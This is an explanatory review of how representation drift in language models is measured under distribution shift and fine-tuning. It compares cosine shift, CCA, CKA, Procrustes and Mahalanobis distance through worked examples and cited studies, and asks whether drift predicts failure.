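# Representation drift in language models under distribution shift: how it is measured and whether it predicts failure

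## What changes inside a model when its data change

A language model predicts the next piece of a text by converting the text into long lists of numbers and transforming those lists in stages. Representation drift is a measured change in these internal numbers. It comes either from texts unlike those the model was trained on or from further training that changes the model itself. Researchers measure drift to understand what training does, and in the hope of getting an early warning that a model's answers are about to get worse. Measuring it requires access to the model's internals, so most of the published evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and mostly from those with 70 billion parameters or fewer.

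### From a prompt to a table of numbers

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a decoder-only transformer, the design of most current language models, processes these vectors. They pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to every vector twice. An attention block adds information from the same position and earlier positions in the text. A feedforward block then adds an adjustment that depends on that position alone. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

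A hidden state is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. A 20-token prompt in a 48-layer model produces 960 hidden states, each of which may have thousands of coordinates. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a study of how prompts adapt a model to a task, uses a model whose hidden states have 2,304 coordinates.

Comparing many prompts requires a more compact representation. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, represent a layer by an activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Because a prompt has a hidden state for every token, these states must be reduced to a single row, a step called pooling. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) lists the common options: keep only the last token's hidden state, average over all tokens, or take the largest value in each coordinate.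 For a three-token text with hidden states (1, 0), (3, 0) and (2, 6), last-token pooling gives (2, 6), mean pooling gives (2, 2) and max pooling gives (3, 6).

The last token is not reliably the best choice, although it is a natural one because attention in these models only reaches backwards, so only the last hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* compared pooling methods for detecting environmental, social and governance themes in sentences. Last-token pooling did best on the environmental task, and max pooling did best on the other two. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), mean and max pooling behaved alike across model families, while last-token results could be unstable and depended on the model. The methods may give different results partly because they summarize different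 hidden states. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that hidden states in the middle of a text have their own averages and spread, so a direction fitted to them would differ from one fitted at the last token.

Researchers must also choose which layer to measure. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested the hidden states of three models on a benchmark of text-embedding tasks and found that some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. This favours the middle layers for studying what information a model holds. The final layer is still worth measuring because the model computes its output scores directly from it.

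### Four kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or calibrate a model and the data it now processes or trains on. The simplest kind is a new topic. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) held out each of a benchmark's ten text domains in turn, training detectors of machine-written text on the other nine and testing them on the one held out. The standard detector fell well short of its usual performance on all ten.

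A model's data also change when it gets new users. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes the task of predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews. The training reviews come from 5,008 people, none of whom wrote the test reviews. *WILDS* scores a model on this task by its accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile, because a good average can hide poor accuracy for some users.

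In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted a million real queries to OpenAI models, sent from April 2023 to May 2024, by time into twelve "months". A typical prompt from month 4 reads "Make up sentences with this word: impartial". One from month 9 instructs the model to act as a prompt generator for an image program and to follow a set structure. They measured the difference with MAUVE, which scores the overlap between two sets of texts, with values near 1 meaning close similarity. Sets from different periods averaged 0.54, compared with 0.96 for random samples from the whole collection.

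The last kind, altered wording, changes the phrasing but keeps the meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. They discarded any paraphrase that failed automatic checks for equal meaning, and human annotators agreed that the remaining pairs matched 92% to 98% of the time. With altered wording, every new input has a known counterpart among the old ones, unlike inputs from new topics, users or dates.

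### What moved, and what it is compared with

A model's hidden states can drift because its inputs change (input-side drift) or because training changes its weights, the parameters it has learned (training-side drift). The two often occur together. For example, if a company retrains its model on this year's prompts and then compares the new model on new prompts with the old model on old prompts, any difference in hidden states could come from the inputs, the weights, or both. Running the old prompts through the new model as well would isolate the part due to training.

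Comparisons also differ in whether they are paired, meaning that each hidden state has a known counterpart. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) recorded the hidden states of 100 held-out examples per task at three layers before training, then recomputed them after every 400 training samples. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) varied the input instead, comparing a question with its paraphrase in the same model. At each layer, it compared the probabilities the model would give the correct and incorrect answers if it had to reply from that layer. The later layers increasingly favoured the correct answer with the original wording, but moved towards the incorrect one with the paraphrase.

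An unpaired measure compares two sets of hidden states without matching their members. This is often the only option, since a prompt from last April has no counterpart among this month's prompts. But researchers also use unpaired measures where pairs exist. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran the same prompts through a base model and its fine-tuned versions, averaged each model's hidden states into a single centre, and measured the distance between centres. This method is simple and takes little compute, but it can miss large changes. If training makes the hidden states of two prompts swap places, for example, their centre stays the same even though both have moved. The distance between centres can never exceed the average distance between paired states, so a small value doesn't show how far the hidden states of individual prompts moved.

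| | Paired | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| **Input-side** (same weights, different inputs) | The same question in two wordings, such as "Who wrote *Emma*?" and "*Emma* is the work of which author?", in one model; *Hallucination-R1* follows such a pair through the layers | 1,000 prompts from month 4 and 1,000 from month 9 of the data that Seegmiller and Preum used, in one model |
| **Training-side** (different weights, same inputs) | 100 held-out examples before training and after every 400 training samples, as in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* | The centre of a benchmark's hidden states in the base model and in its fine-tuned version, as in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* |

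Comparisons between inputs carry an added risk, because two inputs rarely differ only in the way being studied. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* compared padding with contexts that adapt a model to a task. The padding reproduced prominent geometric features of the drift without improving performance on the task. It served as a matched control, which is a condition that shares every suspected irrelevant cause of drift with the condition under study.

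### What a drift figure has to specify

One common measure is cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For vectors $a$ and $b$ it is

$$1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

where the numerator multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Take a hidden state that moves from (3, 4) to (4, 3). The numerator is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Had the vector doubled to (6, 8), the distance would be 0.

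The straight-line distance between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is about 1.41, or 28% of the original vector's length. The same movement is therefore a drift of 4% by cosine distance and 28% by straight-line distance. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports cosine distances of about 11% under ordinary fine-tuning and about 5% under self-distillation, a method that trains a model to stay close to its own earlier outputs. If the vectors kept their length, 11% would correspond to a straight-line movement of about 47%.

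The amount of drift reported depends on the choice of problems, layer and token position as well as the measure. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a 48-layer model on seven word-inflection tasks in succession and ran the same mathematics and programming problems through it before and after. The model has 125 billion parameters in its main network, which makes it larger than most in this literature. One version of the experiment trained a single LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Drift was measured as straight-line distance relative to the length of the original representation. At the end of the prompt, it was 97% for mathematics and 39% for programming. On the mathematics problems, it was 13% at the first layer, 139% at layer 36 and 100% at the last. Drift on those problems was also lower a quarter of the way into the answer, at 50% compared with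 97% at the end of the prompt.

Different measures of drift can even rank methods in opposite orders. On mathematics, giving each task a fresh adapter and merging it into the model produced less drift than the other method by relative distance (64% against 97%) but more by CKA (0.13 against 0.37). CKA is a similarity score that is unaffected by rotation and uniform rescaling, and a score of 1 means identical geometry.

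Measured drift also depends on the reference model. In a third version, Wu trained only a lookup table attached to the model. Each task moved the hidden states on mathematics problems by roughly 26% of their original length from the previous checkpoint. Seven moves of that size in unrelated directions would add up to about 69%, but after all seven tasks the distance from the original model was only 26%, because later tasks largely undid the movement from earlier ones.

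A drift value is defined only for a given reference model, set of inputs, layer, measure, and token position or pooling method. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026), which presents a training method for diffusion language models, specifies all of these. It measures drift from the pretrained base model at every layer, on 100 samples of Wikipedia text, as one minus the cosine similarity between mean-pooled hidden states. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) instead uses "representation drift" to mean the change in hidden states from one token to the next as a model writes, which involves no reference model or shift in the data. It also cautions that the typical norm of a hidden state depends on the architecture, so raw distances from different models are not comparable.

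In neuroscience, "representational drift" has a narrower meaning. *Stability through plasticity* (Natrajan and Fitzgerald, 2025) applies the term to neural activity that changes without discernible learning, forgetting or change in behaviour. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (Yuan, Serences and Aoi, 2026) summarises a landmark experiment in which neurons of mice that had already mastered a maze gradually shifted the locations to which they responded. Drift therefore does not in itself imply damage. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that the hidden states of simple artificial networks can change while the network's function stays the same.

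### Failure, and how to relate drift to it

Behavioural failure is a measured worsening of a model's outputs, such as lower accuracy, more false statements or more harmful answers. An average score can hide it. Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing typically changed overall accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points but changed the grade on up to 23% of questions.

Not every changed grade is a failure, though. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5 was right on 9.1% of questions in their original wording, and on 6.8% when each question was given its most frequent grade across all wordings. The two grades differed for 21.8% of questions. At most 15.9% of questions (9.1 plus 6.8) could have changed to or from a correct answer. In the rest, at least 5.9% of questions, the model must have switched between a wrong answer and no attempt, and switching from a wrong answer to no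 attempt is hardly worse.

Some studies measure failure against another model instead. Seegmiller and Preum used GPT-4o to compare a model trained on older or otherwise mismatched prompts with one trained on prompts like those in the test. The mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37% when the shift was in time, and lost 88% and won 2% when it was between user groups. These results show the benefit of training on better-matched data, which is not quite the same as showing that a model has become worse than it was. Prompts from different user groups overlapped slightly more than prompts from different periods (0.61 against 0.54), so the shift that measured smaller did more harm.

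Correlation is one of two statistics used to connect drift with failure. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. If three fine-tuned models drift by 10%, 20% and 30% and lose 2, 4 and 6 points of accuracy, the correlation is 1. If they lose 2, 6 and 4 points, it is 0.5, but with only three models that could easily be chance. Correlation can also compare two patterns of activity. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained a small recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks in turn while replaying old examples. Between the most distant checkpoints, the correlation of the network's activity on the same test trials fell to 0.59, although accuracy stayed at 0.95 or higher on almost every task it had learned.

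AUROC is used when the aim is to flag individual failures. It is the probability that a detector scores a random failure higher than a random correct answer. Suppose a drift-based detector scores two prompts the model got wrong at 0.9 and 0.4, and two it got right at 0.5 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a detector with a perfect AUROC needs a threshold to raise an alarm, and a threshold chosen on one set of prompts may not suit another.

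## Measuring change on the same inputs: cosine shift, CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance

In a paired comparison, such as running the same prompts before and after training, researchers can measure how far each hidden state moved or compare the two activation matrices as wholes. Five common measures are cosine shift, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), centred kernel alignment (CKA), orthogonal Procrustes distance and the correlation of dissimilarity matrices. They differ mainly in their invariances, the transformations of the hidden states that leave the score unchanged, so a measure cannot detect drift that takes the form of one of its invariances.

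A small example makes the differences concrete. Four inputs have hidden states with two coordinates each: A is at (10, 0), B at (−10, 0), C at (0, 1) and D at (0, −1). A and B are far apart on the first coordinate, while C and D are close together on the second. Suppose training does one of three things to them:

- A collapse sets the second coordinate to zero. C and D both land on (0, 0), and no later layer can tell them apart.
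- A squeeze divides the second coordinate by 1,000. C and D remain distinct, but they are now 0.002 apart instead of 2.
- A rotation turns everything by 90 degrees, to (0, 10), (0, −10), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). All distances between the inputs stay the same.

In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are the activation matrices before and after the change, each covering $n$ inputs and $p$ coordinates. Input $i$ has hidden state $x_i$ before the change and $y_i$ after it.

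### Cosine shift

The simplest approach is to compute the cosine distance between each hidden state and its counterpart, then average over the inputs:

$$\text{cosine shift}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}.$$

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) applied this formula to Qwen3-0.6B, a small 28-layer model, and a public version of it with extra reinforcement learning. On 400 prompts, the shift at the final layer was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. A probe trained afresh on the new hidden states still separated reasoning questions from factual ones with an AUROC of 1.00. However, the task was easy, as a classifier using only the words of the prompt reached 0.99, so the result is weak evidence about whether subtler information survived.

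Cosine shift stays the same if any hidden state is multiplied by a positive number, even a different number for each input. It changes if one model's hidden states rotate or move by a constant vector while the other's stay fixed. In the example, the rotation puts every hidden state at right angles to its old position, so each cosine is 0 and the shift is 1. The squeeze gives a shift of 0 because C and D keep their directions. The collapse leaves the measure undefined for C and D because a vector of zeros has no direction.

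A large component common to all the hidden states can also hide a change. If we add 100 to both coordinates of every point, before and after the collapse, C moves from (100, 101) to (100, 100). Its cosine distance is about 0.00001, even though C and D have again become identical. Subtracting the average hidden state first avoids this problem.

### CCA, and why it needs so many inputs

CCA compares the matrices as wholes. The first step is to centre them, subtracting from each column its own average. The next is to find a weighted sum of $X$'s columns and a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns whose values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. Repeating the search, with each new sum uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same matrix, gives $p$ correlations, and the usual score is their mean:

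$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\operatorname{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yv_i),\qquad \text{CCA}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i .$$

Constant shifts and invertible linear maps, such as rotations, stretches and shears, never change the CCA score. The rotation in the example therefore scores 1, and so does the squeeze, since multiplying by 1,000 would reverse it. The collapse can't be reversed, and it leaves one correlation of 1 and one of 0, for a mean of 0.5. The score therefore falls when C and D become identical, but not when they become almost identical.

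A popular variant, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first discards low-variance directions as noise. According to Klabunde and colleagues, it usually keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. In the example, the first coordinate alone explains 200/202, or 99.01%, of the variance, so SVCCA would drop the second coordinate before the comparison and give the collapse a perfect score.

The argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps is that a network can compensate for any of them. If training replaces a layer's output $X$ with $XA$, and the next weights $W$ with $A^{-1}W$, the network computes the same function as before. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) accepted this argument but proved that a measure with this invariance usually can't distinguish representations in a layer with at least as many coordinates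 as there are inputs. In such a layer, the hidden states for $n$ inputs will usually be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Some invertible map then takes them to any other $n$ independent vectors, so the measure must give all such matrices the same score.

For example, three inputs with two coordinates each form a triangle, and stretching, shearing and shifting can turn any triangle into any other. CCA ignores these changes, so it gives every pair of triangles a perfect score unless the points of one lie on a line. The same problem usually arises with language models. The hidden states in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* have 2,304 coordinates, so CCA on 1,000 prompts would normally return 1 whatever training had done.

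Kornblith and colleagues also objected that CCA gives a direction with tiny variance the same weight as one with enormous variance, which more data would not fix. This matters because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along high-variance directions, and networks trained from different random starting points end up with similar high-variance directions.

They tested the measures on ten image classifiers that had the same ten-layer design but started from different random weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. This was true 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 1.4% with CCA when averaging the correlations, 10.6% with CCA when averaging their squares, and 15.1% with the better version of SVCCA. The gap was much smaller for transformers. Every measure did reasonably well on them, and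 the squared version of CCA was among the best. So for language models, the theorem is a stronger reason to avoid CCA than this test is.

### Linear CKA

CKA compares how the inputs relate to one another within each matrix. Two inputs are similar in $X$ if their centred hidden states have a large dot product, and CKA measures how well the pattern of similarities in $X$ matches the one in $Y$. For the linear version there is a shortcut that avoids listing the pairs. After centring both matrices,

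$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^{2}}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotations, reflections, constant shifts and uniform rescaling leave it unchanged, but stretching one coordinate more than another generally does not. This narrower set of invariances is how CKA escapes the theorem.

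For the collapse, $X^{\top}X$ has 200 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while $Y^{\top}Y$ and $Y^{\top}X$ both have 200 and 0. So

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{200^2}{\sqrt{200^2+2^2}\times 200}\approx 0.99995.$$

Losing all difference between C and D barely affects the score because, as Kornblith and colleagues explain, CKA resembles CCA with each direction weighted by its variance. When a matrix is compared with itself, these weights are squared, so the second coordinate, which holds about 1% of the variance in the example, contributes only 4 parts in 40,004, or 0.01%, to the calculation. A distinction that strongly affects a model's answers can therefore disappear without visibly lowering CKA if it lies along a low-variance direction.

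CKA also responds weakly to small changes of any kind. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, show that if a perturbation $E$ turns $X$ into $X+E$, then

$$1-\text{CKA}\;\le\;\frac{2\|E\|_F^{2}}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F}$$

plus terms that are negligible for small $E$. Because $E$ enters squared, halving a small perturbation cuts the fall in CKA to roughly a quarter. Cosine distance behaves similarly.

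Having few inputs also distorts CKA, though differently from CCA. For two matrices of unrelated random noise with $p$ coordinates and $n$ inputs, the standard formula gives roughly $p/(p+n)$. With 2,304 coordinates and 100 inputs that is 0.96, which most readers would take to mean that the representations are nearly identical. Random vectors with so many coordinates are almost perpendicular, so both matrices show the same pattern, with every input about equally unrelated to every other. The inflation is smaller for real hidden states because their variance is usually concentrated in far fewer directions. Klabunde and colleagues still stress that a corrected estimator is important when there are fewer inputs than coordinates.

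### Procrustes distance and dissimilarity matrices

Orthogonal Procrustes distance comes from laying one set of points over the other. The procedure is to find the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings $X$ as close as possible to $Y$, then measure the gap that remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\|XQ-Y\|_F=\sqrt{\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^{\top}Y\|_*}.$$

The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For the matrices in the example, this is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The Procrustes distance is $\sqrt{202+200-2\times 200}$, or about 1.41, for the collapse and 0 for the rotation. The collapse distance is 10% of the original matrix's overall size of 14.2. Procrustes distance is much more sensitive than CKA to the loss of the difference between C and D, although neither measure can detect a rotation.

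The plain Procrustes distance does change with rescaling and constant shifts. Doubling every hidden state in the example would produce a distance of 14.2. To ignore such changes, researchers can first centre both matrices and scale them to the same norm. They can also compute what Klabunde and colleagues call aligned cosine similarity, the average cosine after applying the rotation that best fits $X$ to $Y$. If the ordinary cosine shift is large but the shift after alignment is small, most of the directional change was a shared rotation.

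The last measure needs no alignment at all. It comes from neuroscience, where it is known as representational similarity analysis. The steps are to compute the distance between every pair of inputs within $X$, do the same within $Y$, and correlate the two lists:

$$r=\operatorname{corr}\big(\|x_i-x_j\|,\;\|y_i-y_j\|\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

The four points form six pairs. Their distances are 20 for A and B, 2 for C and D, and about 10.05 for the other four. After the collapse they are 20, 0 and 10, and the correlation between the old and new distances is 0.996. Correlating ranks instead of values, as the method's inventors did, gives exactly 1, because the order of the distances hasn't changed. With straight-line distances, the measure is unaffected by rotations, reflections, constant shifts and uniform rescaling. Other distances have different invariances. For example, the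 original version used correlations between the vectors, which a rotation can change.

| Measure | Value if nothing changes | Changes to one matrix that it ignores | Collapse | Squeeze | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine shift | 0 | Positive rescaling of any hidden state | 0 for A and B, undefined for C and D | 0 | 1 |
| Mean CCA | 1 | Any invertible linear map; constant shifts | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
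| Linear CKA | 1 | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, constant shifts | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | Rotation, reflection | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Correlation of straight-line distances | 1 | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, constant shifts | 0.996 | 0.996 | 1 |

### Whether a rotation should count as drift

Four of the five measures show no change after the 90-degree rotation, while cosine shift shows every hidden state at right angles to its original direction. Either result can be defended, depending on the readout. Suppose a fixed readout separates A from B by the sign of the first coordinate. After the rotation, that coordinate is 0 for both inputs, so the readout fails even though the distance between their hidden states is unchanged. If the later layers had rotated in the same way, the model's answers would stay the same.

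Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores rotations because they were comparing networks trained from different random starts, where the same coordinate need not serve the same purpose in each network. Fine-tuning starts from the base model, so the two models' coordinates correspond at first, and training causes any later rotation between them. It therefore makes sense for studies of fine-tuning to report cosine shift, which is sensitive to rotation, alongside CKA or Procrustes distance.

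The two kinds of measure can give almost unrelated results. Usama and Chang ran 100 queries through 17 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with and without various system prompts (standing instructions that precede a user's message). CKA had a correlation of 0.99 with Procrustes distance but only 0.03 with cosine similarity. The study computed cosine similarity between whole activation matrices, each flattened into one vector, so cosines computed input by input might have agreed somewhat better with CKA.

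Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something like the rotation in the example in a large model. They compared Llama-3.1-70B reading web text with its instruction-tuned version reading its own replies. For each, they grouped hidden states by features such as the model's uncertainty about the next token, then averaged each group. After centring, the cosine similarity between corresponding averages was close to zero across all 80 layers. CKA was between 0.2 and 0.5, so the groups partly kept their arrangement relative to one another, but in new directions.

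The apparent rotation cannot be attributed to instruction tuning alone, because the inputs differed as well as the weights. In a control, Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the instruction-tuned model and the chat format fixed but replaced the model's replies with another model's. The directions were still nearly at right angles. Most of the rotation therefore seems to depend on whether the model itself generated the text it is processing, which makes it largely input-side drift.

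### Where fine-tuning changes a model

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version layer by layer shows where training-side drift occurs. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied the widest range of model sizes, using Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because both offer versions fine-tuned only on example responses, without later training on human preferences. For each of seven benchmarks, they compared the models on up to 1,000 inputs, averaging the hidden states over each input's tokens.

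Fine-tuning changed the models' hidden states little until near the output. In OLMo2-32B, CKA between the base and fine-tuned versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. Cosine similarity also dropped in the late layers. The distance between the centres of the two versions' hidden states was below 1.0 in most layers and rose above 12 in the final five.

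The jump in that last figure is hard to interpret because hidden states in both versions grow much larger near the output. Their largest singular value, a measure of overall scale, passed 500 in the last fifth of the layers, so a shift of 12 may be modest. The fall in CKA is better evidence that late layers change more, since uniform growth would not affect CKA.

Two further measurements suggest why the change is concentrated there. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models and measured how far the attention weights moved. In OLMo2-13B, the weights moved by about 0.05 in early layers and more than 0.10 in the last one, and layers whose weights moved further tended to have lower cosine similarity (correlation −0.79). They also tried to predict the next token directly from each layer of OLMo2-32B. Accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers, then rose above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice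 knowledge test, within the last 14. The layers that drift most are therefore the ones that turn the model's processing into particular words.

*One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) fits this explanation. It compared copies of a model fine-tuned for different languages. Even at layer 36, the last layer it reports, CKA between copies was often above 0.95 on the source side of the translation. It was sometimes below 0.20 on the target side, where the copies have to produce different languages. A late-layer CKA score can therefore depend heavily on which tokens are used to compute it.

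How much the upper layers change also depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025), which presents a method for training small slices of a model's weights, used CKA to compare models before and after fine-tuning on several language tasks. Models trained to recognise paraphrases or duplicate questions stayed close to the original at every layer. Models trained to classify sentiment or judge whether sentences are grammatical drifted in the upper layers, and drifted more when more weights were trained.

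The profile of CKA across layers seems reproducible. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) computed CKA at each layer on 150 prompts and found the largest divergence at the third-to-last layer. Paraphrasing the prompts gave nearly the same profile (a correlation of 0.99), and so did repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds.

Several experiments suggest that the useful changes from fine-tuning are not concentrated in the late layers. When Zhao and colleagues exchanged blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned OLMo2-13B, replacing the last fifth lowered accuracy on MMLU by 0.2 percentage points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. Differences that small could be noise, but their training experiments gave larger ones. OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after they trained added weights in just one fifth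 of its layers, away from both ends, and 28% after they spread a similar number of weights over every layer. Training only the last fifth of OLMo2-1B gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned each of four models, of up to 7 billion parameters, for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The geometry of the hidden states changed most in the last tenth of the layers. They also estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the right answer by approximating the effect of feeding it information from a corrupted prompt. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most.

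Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, did find a link between CKA and importance, but they used CKA to compare neighbouring layers within a single model before any fine-tuning, looking for places where the representation changed abruptly. They then fine-tuned five models on five datasets each and restored a few layers at a time to their earlier weights. Restoring the layers around those abrupt changes reduced performance on the new task the most, and the ranking of layers was similar across datasets. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, because a layer can change its input greatly and be essential to the task even if fine-tuning changes its output only slightly.

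## Measuring the distance between two sets of inputs

Most new prompts have no counterpart among the old ones, so researchers can't use paired measures on them. Instead, they compare the new hidden states with a reference set of hidden states from familiar inputs. Out-of-distribution detection scores a single new input by its distance from the reference set, for instance so that a system can decline to answer when that distance is large. A two-sample test checks whether a whole batch of new inputs plausibly came from the same distribution as the reference inputs.

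A batch can differ from the reference set even if no single input looks odd. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) deals with attackers who copy a commercial model by sending it many queries and training on the replies. Each query may be plausible on its own, so the evidence accumulates only over a window of traffic. Conversely, one bizarre prompt among 1,000 ordinary ones barely changes a batch statistic.

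### Mahalanobis distance

Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance therefore measures how far an input lies from the centre of the reference cloud relative to the cloud's usual spread in that direction. The first step is to average the reference hidden states to get a centre $\mu$. The next is to compute their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The distance of a new hidden state $x$ is then

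$$d_M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

Many papers leave out the square root, which doesn't affect the ranking of inputs.

Suppose a reference cloud has mean zero, standard deviations of 10 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second, and no correlation between the two. The point (10, 0) then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1. The point (0, 5) is half as far from the centre in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis distance is 5. *ReMaD* (2026) explains that straight-line distance assumes round clusters, while Mahalanobis distance can fit elongated ones.

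Dividing by the variance makes the measure sensitive to low-variance directions, which have little effect on CKA, but researchers must then estimate those small variances well. For hidden states with 2,304 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 2.7 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless there are more than 2,304 reference inputs. Researchers often add a small constant to its diagonal to fix this.

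Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a second, broader cloud of general text, with centre $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$\text{RMD}(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)-(x-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(x-\mu_0).$$

Suppose the general cloud also has mean zero, but variances of 100 and 25. The point (30, 0) has a squared distance of 9 from both clouds, so its relative score is 0. It is as unusual for text in general as it is for the reference domain. The point (0, 5) has a squared distance of 25 from the reference cloud and 1 from the general cloud, so its relative score is 24, which is strong evidence of a different domain.

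Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested both versions in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They used models with an encoder, which reads the source text, and a decoder, which writes the output. One model summarized BBC news articles. For each article, they averaged the encoder's final-layer hidden states over all tokens. They fitted one of the two clouds to 10,000 BBC articles and the other to 10,000 general web pages.

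Both measures easily distinguished casual dialogues from familiar text, with AUROCs of 0.995 for the plain distance and 0.999 for the relative one. News from CNN and the Daily Mail was harder to distinguish, at 0.651 and 0.828. When Ren and colleagues used the decoder's hidden states for the summaries instead, the plain distance reached 0.944 on this news. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, scored 0.424, worse than guessing. The shift could still matter a great deal, since the model sometimes summarized a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

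The same measures failed on legal texts given to an English-to-French translation model. On the encoder's hidden states, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.511 and the relative distance had an AUROC of 0.389. Ren and colleagues found that the legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, which may explain why the model represented them as similar to that data.

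### Clouds with several clusters

A mean and a covariance matrix are a poor summary of inputs that form separate clusters. Suppose half of the reference inputs have a first coordinate of −10 and the other half 10, while the second coordinate still has a variance of 1. The overall mean is still zero, and the first coordinate's variance is still 100. A new input at (0, 0) falls in the empty gap between the clusters, but its Mahalanobis distance is 0, the lowest possible score. It therefore counts as more normal than the centre of either cluster, which has a distance of 1.

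Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, found this problem in translation models. They projected the encoder's hidden states onto two dimensions, for familiar texts and for texts in another language, and saw several clusters where the method assumes one. The plots don't show how much this harms detection. In their experiments, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.92 for texts in the wrong language and 0.78 for texts from a new domain. A score based only on the model's output probabilities, with no reference inputs, reached 0.95 and 0.85. On dialogue, however, Mahalanobis distance did better, at 0.84 against 0.79.

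If the inputs have labels, researchers can give each class its own centre and measure an input's distance to the nearest one. In the example, (0, 0) would then be 10 units from the nearest centre, along a direction in which the clusters have no width. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, did this with a model fine-tuned to sort requests to a digital assistant into 150 intents. Using the distance to detect requests outside those intents gave an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for using the classifier's lack of confidence. Some of the remaining errors were due to incorrect labels. For example, the dataset marked a request for the day's weather forecast as outside the 150 intents, although weather was one of them.

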